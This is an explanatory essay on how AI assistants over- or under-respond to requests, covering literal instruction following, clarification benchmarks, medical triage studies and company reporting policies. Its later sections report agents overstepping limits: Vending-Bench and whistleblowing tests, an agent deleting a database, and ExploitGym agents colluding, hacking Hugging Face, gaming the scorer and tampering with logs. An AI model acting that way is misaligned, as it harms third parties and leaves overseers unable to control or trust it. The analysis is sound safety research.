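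An assistant that followed either document would not send forty vehicles for a broken hip. The case of the terrified parent who sincerely wants all forty is harder. Anthropic generally places ethics above helpfulness, so harm to other patients can outweigh the parent's wish. OpenAI includes minimising harm among its five values. But in October it moved its principle on controlling side effects from root level, which users cannot change, to user level, where they can explicitly override it. thezvi regrets the move but notes an opinion that it makes no practical difference. A parent who said outright that the other patients did not matter might override that principle, but the Spec's other rules on harm would still apply.

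These documents describe the companies' aims. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI made a similar admission about its current models.

### Models that volunteer and models that wait

Practical guides for developers also show that the balance between following the wording of a request and inferring its intent has shifted from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* says that the model, released in 2025, was trained to follow instructions "more closely and more literally" than its predecessors, which inferred more freely what users and developers wanted. According to OpenAI, this made the new model easier for developers to steer, and one firm, clear sentence was almost always enough to correct unexpected behavior.

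Anthropic described a similar change in its Claude 4 models, which it trained to follow instructions more precisely. Customers who liked the way earlier models went "above and beyond" might now have to ask for it. A developer who wants an elaborate analytics dashboard, for example, should ask for as many useful features as possible instead of expecting Claude to add them. The guide also offers two ready-made instructions, one for having Claude act on its best guess when the user's intent is unclear and one for having it wait until the user clearly asks for a change.

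The shift went further with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. In *The Ultimate Guide to Claude Opus 4.7*, Huryn (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning, from its migration guide, that the model "takes the instructions literally" and "will not silently generalize". If a user asks such a model to correct the spelling in the first paragraph, it does not correct the second. Huryn reports that Opus 4.7 did better than its predecessor on coding and structured work but worse at following vague prompts. Anthropic also listed literal instruction following among the traits of Opus 4.8 that developers should know about.

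In an emergency, a model that doesn't generalise could easily do too little. After a crash, a caller might ask for an ambulance for their wife and forget to mention the other driver. A literal assistant would send one ambulance, for the wife only.

A model can read a request narrowly and still do a lot of work on it. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 thinks more than its predecessor at high effort settings, which makes it more reliable but also produces more text, and lets users control this separately. Not all recent models have become restrained, either. Anthropic's Fable model built its own tools to find Simon Willison's stray scroll bar.

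More recently, OpenAI has told developers that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from late 2026, may propose a step and wait for confirmation when intent is unclear. For longer tasks, OpenAI recommends letting the model make reasonable assumptions and keep working. If an assistant stops overnight to ask for permission, it may do nothing until someone answers in the morning.

These differences create work for anyone who changes models, because an instruction that produced a sensible amount of help before an upgrade may produce too much or too little afterward. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* therefore begins with how individual models behave differently and what developers should change in their prompts.

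### The case for following the wording

People who want assistants to follow the wording closely can accept that speakers leave things out and still argue that the speaker, not the machine, should supply what is missing.

A literal assistant is easier to predict from its instructions, and its developers can test each instruction before the public uses it. Anthropic accepts that specific rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", and uses some for especially dangerous requests. It also thinks clear rules make a model harder to manipulate. For example, a stranger who wants more ambulances sent can try to persuade an assistant that infers what the speaker wants that the speaker is playing down an injury. The same argument should not affect an assistant that sends only what the speaker orders.

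Literal mistakes are also easier to correct. If the assistant sends one ambulance to a crash with two casualties, the caller can see what the order lacked and ask for another. But if it sends five because it has inferred that callers in this district tend to understate things, the developer has to find that inference, which doesn't appear in the order, and may discover that it has affected thousands of other calls.

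An assistant that keeps looking for a better request behind the one it was given can also end up making decisions that belong to the user. A person may want one ambulance, no ambulance or help from a particular neighbour, and may not want to explain why. A company that trains its assistant to second-guess such choices would be imposing one view of good decisions on millions of people, a role much like the one OpenAI says it does not want.

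Blame is also easier to assign when an assistant takes requests literally. Suppose a caller orders one ambulance, the assistant sends two because it suspects a second casualty, and a patient elsewhere dies waiting. If the assistant was designed to infer what callers want, an inquiry would have to establish what the caller wanted, what the assistant could have known and whether its guess was reasonable. If it was designed to follow orders literally, the inquiry could compare the order with what the assistant sent. It would investigate the developer if they differed, and otherwise the caller or whoever let callers order ambulances directly.

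This argument is strong when the person giving instructions has time to write them carefully. A developer who sets up an ambulance service's software can test a standing order, find what is missing and add a sentence, while a person on a sliding ladder has only one attempt at asking for help. Google's advice to say "call 911" instead of "call an ambulance" made the phone's behaviour predictable to Google, but probably not to a frightened user who had never read the advice.

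Literalness also offers less protection when a request is vague. Deleting every file is one way to clean up a desktop, and sending every vehicle is one way to help. A defender of literalness could reply that a careful developer would make the assistant ask about vague requests, or at least avoid irreversible actions. That would be a sensible default, but it relies on the developer having predicted what users would and would not want. As for blame, human dispatchers also have to interpret what callers say. Judging whether they did so reasonably is harder than comparing two lines in a log, but it is a familiar task for an inquiry.

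An assistant could follow an ambulance service's written limits closely and interpret a caller's shout generously within them. The service would keep much of the predictability it needs, and the caller would not have to speak precisely.

### Whether models ask when something is missing

These rules depend on models noticing that a request is incomplete. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that language models often settle on one reading of an incomplete question and give a confident wrong answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) partly attributes this to developers training models mainly to answer questions, not to decide when to ask one. It also warns that the risk is greater for agents, because they may be unable to undo a premature action.

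One way to test this is to take a complete task and remove something important. *LHAW* (2026) does so with long tasks for agents, and gives the agent a tool for asking the user questions. A simulated user answers with the complete original instructions to hand. A subset of these tasks appears in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which removes information such as the goal, a constraint or a necessary input. In one of its experiments, three models each worked through 100 sessions at a simulated company, with the question tool available but no obligation to use it:

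| | Sessions with at least one question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

Even the model that asked questions most often asked none in about half of the sessions. When the models did ask, they usually asked late. The longest tasks at the simulated company took 49 actions, and 43% of that is about 21. A dispatcher who behaved this way would send vehicles long before asking what had happened. Not asking may have been reasonable in some cases, since an agent can sometimes find a missing detail in the company's files, and some of the early actions may only have been searches for it.

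The ranking is almost the reverse of the one in the block-building game, where Gemini asked the most questions and GPT almost none. The models were not identical, but the contrast suggests that a developer's general rules about asking do not alone determine how often its models ask. The task, the tools and the stated penalty for a question probably matter too.

How often agents are found to ask may also depend on how a study counts questions. *LHAW* counts an agent as asking only if it uses the question tool. *AM-Bench* (2026), which compares agents across models and harnesses, used GPT-5.5 to find requests for clarification in the records of what each agent did. An agent that wrote "which account did you mean?" in its notes and carried on could count as asking under *AM-Bench*'s method but not under *LHAW*'s.

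Asking is useful only if the answer improves the result, so *LHAW* also measures how much performance improves per question. Suppose an agent completes 40% of tasks with incomplete instructions when it doesn't ask, and 60% when it asks an average of two questions. The gain is ten percentage points per question, but it would be only four if the agent needed five questions to reach 60%. The researchers also told agents that asking had a downside, to see how their behaviour changed.

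The block-building game gives a clearer idea of what too many questions can do. Under that game's scoring, the published averages imply these totals over 40 instructions:

| | Points from building | Lost to questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 315 | 90 | 225 |
| GPT-5.1 | 185 | 1 | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 285 | 119 | 166 |

Gemini built many more structures correctly than GPT but scored lower because it also asked questions of the speaker whose omissions were easy to fill in. With a penalty of 4 points per question instead of 5, Gemini would have finished slightly ahead, so the ranking depends on how much a question bothers the person answering it. Similarly, the earlier emergency calculation depends on how much harm a delay does.

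Simply telling a model to ask more does not solve the problem. When Li and colleagues tried it, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose a training method that rewards a question according to how much the reply helps:

gain = log P(right answer | request and reply) − log P(right answer | request)

A separate model, which stays unchanged during training, estimates both probabilities. Suppose the reply to "Are you hurt?" raises the probability of the right response from 0.50 to 0.95, for a gain of 0.64. "Can you tell me more?" might get only "Please hurry!" and raise the probability to 0.55, for a gain of 0.10. The model being trained also receives a bonus or penalty at the end that depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which is meant to teach it when to ask a question.

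The method requires training examples with a known right answer and a label marking each request as clear or ambiguous. Researchers can supply both for a quiz question. For a shout of "Help!" they would need records of real calls and of what each patient turned out to need, including calls that nobody could answer.

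## AI assistants that alert the authorities, or fail to

The assistant that sends the whole fleet is a made-up example, but in a simulation, a real language model tried to report a two-dollar daily charge to the FBI. Other models have told patients with dangerous symptoms to see a doctor within a day or two. Companies that run chatbots also have to decide whom to tell, if anyone, when a user seems to be in danger or likely to harm someone else.

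### Two dollars a day

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine to run for their company, Andon Labs. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It emailed suppliers, set prices and directed a second program that stocked the machine and collected the cash. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and a run ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

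In the shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It also misread a rule about unpaid fees as meaning that the business would fail after ten days without sales. It looked for a nonexistent support team, then announced it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the model treated this as theft and wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. By its own count it had lost $24 and still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. It received only automatic reminders to continue its mission, which it refused to do on the grounds that the matter now belonged to law enforcement.

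The model misread one rule, but its false beliefs about the facts caused most of its mistakes. It emailed the complaint centre about a crime that had not happened, but this would have been a fairly ordinary and correct response from a business owner whose account really was being drained. Abandoning the business was an overreaction even to the problem the model first thought it had, since it only needed to wait for the delivery, but nobody in the simulation could tell it that.

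The reaction of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was more clearly out of proportion. It had checked its stock once, before some goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 over goods worth $272.50, which would have been absurd even if the supplier had cheated it.

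These were the most extreme cases, but failed runs were common. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs, o3-mini in four, GPT-4o mini in two and Gemini 1.5 Flash in one. The trouble usually began when a delivery the model expected in the morning arrived later in the day. Backlund and Petersson found little sign that full memory caused the failures, because the correlation between when a model's memory filled up and when its sales stopped was only 0.17. Sonnet still averaged $2,218, against $844 for the one person who tried the task, so a good average did not rule out such failures.

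A run's final score doesn't show what happened during it. Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, which matches the balance in its messages about the FBI and is higher than the average result for four of the other models. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, argues more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. It also mentions Vending-Bench 2, a successor to the original benchmark that lasts a simulated year. The models in the original tests are now old, and five runs of each were too few to show how often even those models would write to the FBI.

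### Told to take initiative

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 4, would contact the authorities about much more serious matters. Willison quotes the passage from the model's system card, in which Anthropic describes its tests. When the model's users were doing something seriously wrong, and it had access to a command line and standing instructions that included something like "take initiative", it frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic called this "high-agency behavior" and advised users to be careful with such instructions in situations that might look ethically questionable.

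Unlike Sonnet, Opus 4 had judged the facts correctly, at least within the fiction, because the testers had written the wrongdoing into the scenario. The instruction was as vague as "Help!" A company that tells its software to take initiative presumably wants it to finish the work without constant prompting, and a company that is breaking the law certainly does not want it to email the police. Opus 4 therefore did more than the speaker intended.

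The speaker's intent is a poor standard here, though, because the speaker is the wrongdoer. A defender of the model could say that the victims matter too, and that a human employee with the same evidence might have a duty to report it. The model could still refuse to help, or raise the problem with the user, without writing to journalists. It also sees only the files it is given and may be unable to check them. The evidence in the tests was made up, and someone who wanted to harm an honest company could plant forged documents where its assistant would read them.

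The developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench, which shows models evidence of wrongdoing and records whether they contact the authorities or the media. Willison (2025) recreated it and concluded in *How often do LLMs snitch* that the problem was less specific to Claude than people had assumed. In July 2025 Browne said that xAI's Grok 4 would always report its user, according to Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds*.

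The tests are better evidence of what models can do than of what they usually do. *What can be learned from scary demos*, a post about one version of the test, agrees that many other models contacted the authorities, but describes the setup as weird. It suggests that such a demonstration may tell us little about harmless everyday use, but still shows that a user who wanted this behaviour could get it. The test gives the model a damning file, a way to send email and an order to be bold, which make reporting the most obvious thing to do. In an office, the file would be one of thousands, and there would probably be no order to be bold.

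### Chatbots that judge how urgent a problem is

Besides overreacting to a two-dollar fee, a model can do too little, for example by telling a patient to wait. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health to answer the public's medical questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the service within days of its launch. They used 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care. The service had to choose between monitoring the problem at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, and going to an emergency department at once. Three doctors had decided the right answers beforehand.

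In clear emergencies, the service advised less urgent care than the doctors had in 33 of 64 responses (52% under-triage). In cases that needed no doctor, it advised more urgent care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses (65% over-triage), mostly by one level and never to an emergency department. Across all 480 responses to cases with one right answer, the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives 9.0% under-triage and 24.8% over-triage. The service therefore advised too much care more often than too little, but advising too little was the more dangerous mistake.

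The 52% comes from two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and the service missed none of them in 128 responses. Across all six conditions, it missed 17%.

The assistant usually understood what the patient wrote. In some of the asthma responses, it named an early sign of failing breathing but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It also recognised the ketoacidosis, but called it early or mild and suggested seeing a doctor within two days. It underestimated the danger and so chose too small a response.

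In cases with two acceptable answers, the recommendation also shifted more often when a friend or relative had played down the symptoms (13.3% of responses, compared with 3.3% otherwise). Nearly all the shifted answers were still acceptable. But an emergency assistant may well hear someone nearby say that it's nothing, and should not give that too much weight.

Adding normal test results and examination findings to the minor cases cut over-triage from 95% to 34%. In the emergencies, including test results and examination findings did not reduce errors. The service missed 56% of cases that included them and 47% of cases that did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

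#### What the format did to the result

The prompt required the service to choose an option even if it would normally ask a question first. According to Pulse Today, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format mattered by giving the same 60 cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

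On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged in 17% of responses with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might write them and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. It was 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten messages with one letter. All the free answers counted as misses told the patient to see a doctor the same day, and many added that the patient should go to an emergency department if, for example, a blood reading was high. The scale had no level for same-day visits, so the scorers put these answers in the 24–48 hour category.

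The format could also have the opposite effect. In a separate experiment with an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of 25 responses when it had to answer with a letter, but in all 25 when it could write freely. A doctor who reviewed some of the answers doubted that the original asthma case needed an emergency department. The 52% is therefore weak evidence about how often chatbots endanger patients. The replication does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe either, because it tested other models and the doctor reviewed only 24 answers.

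In about 60% of the free answers, the model made its advice depend on something it did not know, and in 37% it asked the patient a question. Gemini 3 Flash asked a question in 52% of its answers, although it had asked none in the simulated company described earlier, so the setting matters. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want future tests to include scripted replies from the patient. A test that allows only one message scores a sensible clarifying question as if it were the final advice.

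#### Rates in other evaluations

Three further evaluations report both error rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems, *Large language models for late-life depression* covers depression in older people, and *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* covers calls from cancer patients. The table lists them with the two studies above.

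| Cases | System | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, one right answer | ChatGPT Health | 9.0% | 24.8% |
| General, free answers | Six models | 9.5% | 11.8% |
| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| | Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Late-life depression | ChatGPT | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| | Gemini | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| | Doubao | 22.2% | 11.1% |
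| Cancer telephone calls | ChatGPT | 5% | 15% |
| | OpenEvidence | 10% | 20% |

Whether chatbots err towards sending people to hospital or keeping them at home depends on the cases as well as the model, since no chatbot can over-triage a patient who already needs the most urgent care. But within the breathing and depression studies, the systems that under-triaged more also over-triaged more, so they differed in accuracy and not only in caution.

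Overall rates can also look better than the rates for high-risk patients. Among the high-risk breathing cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 16% and Grok 22%. In the cancer study, however, the models recognised every case in the most urgent category. More consistent answers are not necessarily safer. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) found that the model still under-triaged urgent warning signs when its settings made its answers more repeatable.

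For comparison, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review not limited to chatbots, found under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. None of its studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the tools. The dispatchers in Finland and Switzerland under-responded to about one in seven serious cases, but they were handling real calls, and the researchers who studied them defined urgency differently.

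### Crisis messages and ambiguous words

Chatbots often show a standard message with a helpline number when a user seems suicidal. People commonly complain that an ambiguous word can trigger it, as when someone says a deadline is killing them. That would be an error in interpreting the words, as it was when a phone called the emergency services when its owner mentioned charging it to 100%.

The ChatGPT Health study measured the opposite failure. The service was meant to show a banner linking to 988, the American crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each with and without medical test results, and ran 16 versions of each of the resulting 14. The banner appeared in 41 of the 224 responses, or 18%.

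A 27-year-old patient had thought about an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms and history, and in none when it also included normal test results. The alarming words were the same in both versions, so they cannot have triggered the banner by themselves. Normal blood tests don't show whether someone is suicidal, but the service apparently treated them as reassuring.

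Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes Girish Nadkarni, a senior author, as saying that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that they were erratic, because it depends heavily on how one scenario is classed. All but two of the 41 banners came from two scenarios, the patient with thoughts of an overdose and a patient whose antidepressants had failed. In the supplement, the second scenario's name describes the patient's thoughts as "passive", but the table classes them as active. If those thoughts are classed as active, the banner appeared in 6% of the passive cases, the least dangerous group. If they are classed as passive, it appeared in 39%.

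These results don't measure how often the banner appears when it shouldn't, because every patient in the scenarios had suicidal thoughts. Measuring that would require harmless messages with alarming words in them. But many false alarms and many missed crises can easily occur together. Suppose 1,000 of every million conversations involve a real crisis, and the banner appears in 18% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It would reach 180 people in crisis and about 1,000 who weren't. About 85% of the banners would be false alarms, and 820 people in crisis wouldn't see one.

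Showing a banner when none is needed does little harm, so a service can reasonably show one on weak evidence. But a banner may not help much without the right advice around it. In the study of late-life depression, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in eight and Doubao in four.

### When a company tells somebody else

Sending police to somebody's home is a much larger response than showing a banner. OpenAI's rules on when to contact the police drew attention after a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

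An automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. The law firm Edelson, which has pressed OpenAI for answers, cites reporting that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, OpenAI's policy required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before referring a user to the police. The company also said that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

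The Logic reported that Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI and threatened to change the law. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, then wrote to the minister for AI that reviewers had not found credible and imminent planning in June. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may never mention a target, a method and a time in the same conversation. Under the new criteria, it would refer the account to the police. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O’Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban, since the attacker had opened a second account.

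OpenAI had begun changing its protocol before the shooting, several months before the letter, and after the shooting it promised to strengthen the criteria further. The software had detected the account, and nothing in the letter suggests that anybody misread the words. The reviewers judged the danger too low to meet a rule that demanded strong evidence, so both their judgement and the threshold contributed to the under-response. It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the shooting.

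One terrible miss shows that the old threshold could fail, but it doesn't show where the new one should be. Suppose a police visit would certainly prevent an attack, and an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless visit. OpenAI should then refer anyone whose chance of attacking is above about one in 1,000, although at that threshold nearly all the visits would be to people who would never have hurt anyone. The letter gives no figures for how many more users OpenAI will refer to the police, or how many of them will be harmless.

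OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026) describes a smaller response for users who may harm themselves, an optional feature that lets adults name one other adult for the company to alert. It extends the alerts that parents could already receive about teenagers. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT introduces a trusted contact feature for users at risk of self-harm* reports that the feature followed a lawsuit and a BBC investigation. The lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had helped a teenager plan his suicide after he told it about four earlier attempts, and the investigation, in November 2025, reported that ChatGPT had advised a user on how to end her life.

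If the monitoring software detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then look at the case. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in with the user. The message includes nothing the user wrote. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour.

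This is the closest ChatGPT comes to fetching whoever is in the kitchen. The user has already chosen the person, so there is less guesswork about what help they would accept, and the warning gives them a chance to explain an ambiguous remark. A false alarm leads to an awkward phone call instead of a police visit. But the feature does nothing for people who have not named anyone, and an hour is too long for someone who has already taken an overdose. OpenAI does not present it as an emergency service, and ChatGPT still tells users to call one themselves when it judges that they need to.

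## Agents that did more than the task allowed

An agent that misjudges a request can do damage through its actions before anyone reads its answer, whereas a chatbot does damage mostly through what it tells someone.

Simon Willison describes a mild example in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (2026). His full request was a screenshot and one sentence asking the model to look at the application's dependencies (other software the application relies on) and help work out why a stray scroll bar was there. He then walked away from the computer. Fable built its own tools and edited the application's page templates so that the faulty window would open by itself. When the operating system blocked one way of identifying a browser window, Fable found another. It then hit a guardrail and handed over to Opus, another Anthropic model, which found and tested a two-line fix. At full prices the session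 would have cost about $12.

Willison had asked only for the cause, but he presumably wanted the fix too. If this was an over-response, the excess was the $12 cost and how much of his computer the model used. The operating system's refusal may have come from a default setting Willison had never thought about, so it was weak evidence of what he allowed, but Fable treated it purely as a technical problem. Willison was fascinated, and concluded that he needed to restrict what such agents can access. He worried that an agent might be just as persistent in following malicious instructions hidden in something it read.

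Much smaller actions can do more harm. Futurism describes a software engineer who asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, and another employee acted on the answer, which was partly wrong. Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies*, mention an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. A rule that the agent must ask before publishing anything would have prevented the forum post, but a limit on effort would not have, because posting took very little effort.

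### A test that many agents could not pass honestly

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a test OpenAI ran, called ExploitGym, in which each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag. The agents were told to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the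 models could do.

The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks had no solution, because nobody can break into those programs through the specified weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

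Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages on a shared internal service, where about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also reached the internet, found exposed Hugging Face login credentials, took control of some of the company's servers and copied private data. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents a week later. An OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who led the response to an outage in early July did not know how significant this was.

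### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Early accounts assumed that the agents were looking for the answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions and may not have considered this cheating.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could already produce correct ones. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would examine their records and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They therefore looked for a way to make a forbidden solution look like a permitted one. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. Any of these agents could have passed by submitting its flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

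METR used an AI model to label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
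| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents acted mainly because of the scorer, and about 30 mainly because of solutions or records. OpenAI emphasizes solutions more, calling the attempt to look them up online a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both reasons.

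These counts are rough. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail, and the model that assigned them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models behind the attack. METR noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may be too charitable.

### Did they take the task too literally?

In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, written in July before METR's report, Schneier and Raghavan argued that the AI went wrong because it took its goal of getting the highest possible score literally, much as the broom kept fetching water. They added that there were no bad instructions to filter out.

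Read literally, those instructions would have kept the agents out of Hugging Face, because they ruled out every route except the specified weakness. The agents had also understood what the testers wanted. In a sample of 10 to 30 records, METR found that agents often described their own or other agents' behaviour as unintended, and it found no case where an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

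Their attempts to hide what they did support this. At least 20% of the agents that METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. An agent that thought any way of getting the flag was acceptable would have had no reason to hide the one it used. However, the concealment shows only that the agents knew the test's rule about method. The evidence that they knew Hugging Face was off limits comes from their written reasoning.

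Some agents even recognised limits that a literal-minded genie would miss. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, from an account it had no right to use. It asked the other agents first, and dropped the plan when one of them vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get round security. In a later essay, from September, Schneier and Raghavan still wrote that AI could not yet grasp the unstated context of a request. These agents, which were breaking into a company at the time, seem to have grasped a good deal of it.

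The reference to a score is the stronger part of the July explanation. If an agent's fixed objective is to pass the test, the instructions matter to it only as information about what the scorer will accept. That explains the agents' interest in the scorer, and it is the gap between understanding and motivation that MIRI's researchers had warned about. It doesn't explain why some agents risked their own chance of passing to run experiments that would help the others. Many of these agents had little to lose, because they had nearly used up their budgets or believed the scorer would fail them anyway. But one agent that expected to fail still had a very large budget left for further attempts, and agreed to give that up when the others urged it to.

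OpenAI attributes this behaviour to agents adopting goals from one another. In one case, an agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. OpenAI trains some models to work in teams, and one researcher suggested to METR that this could explain why agents treated requests from strangers as assignments. To stay within its limits, such an agent would have needed both to know what OpenAI wanted and to give OpenAI's instructions priority over those of other agents.

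A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and refused to join. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers, but kept using stolen credentials. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. These agents were not typical of all those in the test, though. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them.

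### Why the agents did not give up

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI had built for internal research. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying the model was "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning.

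The expected-value formula shows why an impossible task is dangerous for an agent like this. Suppose a pass is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. Every permitted action then has an expected score of 0, so a forbidden action with even a 1% chance of a pass scores higher on average. If the agent had a 50% chance of solving the task honestly, the same forbidden action would score far lower on average than honest work.

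Testers could give some credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. If that report earned 0.2 points and success earned 1, a forbidden action would need more than a 20% chance of success to be worth trying. But if the scorer could not tell impossible tasks from hard ones and gave the credit for both, the agent would also abandon a task it had a 15% chance of solving honestly, which is an under-response. Subtracting points for leaving the permitted scope avoids this problem, provided the scorer can detect the violation.

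Training may have made the problem worse. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced it. The test's scorer would also have accepted a flag obtained by a forbidden route, so the objective was at fault as well as the agents' disregard for what its designers meant.

None of the agents told a person what was going on. METR searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six in which an agent considered it. Some decided that it wasn't their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone, but they had internet access and didn't use it to look for a way. Claude Opus 4 did contact the authorities in some tests, but in those tests it had been told to take initiative.

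### How often agents break their limits

One incident cannot show how common this behaviour is. In his dissertation, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, Pan (2026) measured some of the conditions that produce it. The models he tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old, but several of his experiments resemble what happened at OpenAI.

In one experiment, the two models worked with simulated tools that sometimes returned errors. Both could recover from errors, but the more errors they tried to work around, the more unsafe actions they took. More frequent errors also led GPT-3.5 to break more constraints. Testing an agent only with tools that work could therefore make it look safer than it is.

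Pan calls this in-context reward hacking, in which feedback during a task makes an agent better at pursuing its objective but also increases side effects, without further training. In another experiment, GPT-4 repeatedly revised its tweets to attract more engagement. The tweets became more engaging but also more toxic, even when the prompt told the model to avoid toxicity. When Pan repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude 3 models, the effect was worse in the larger ones.

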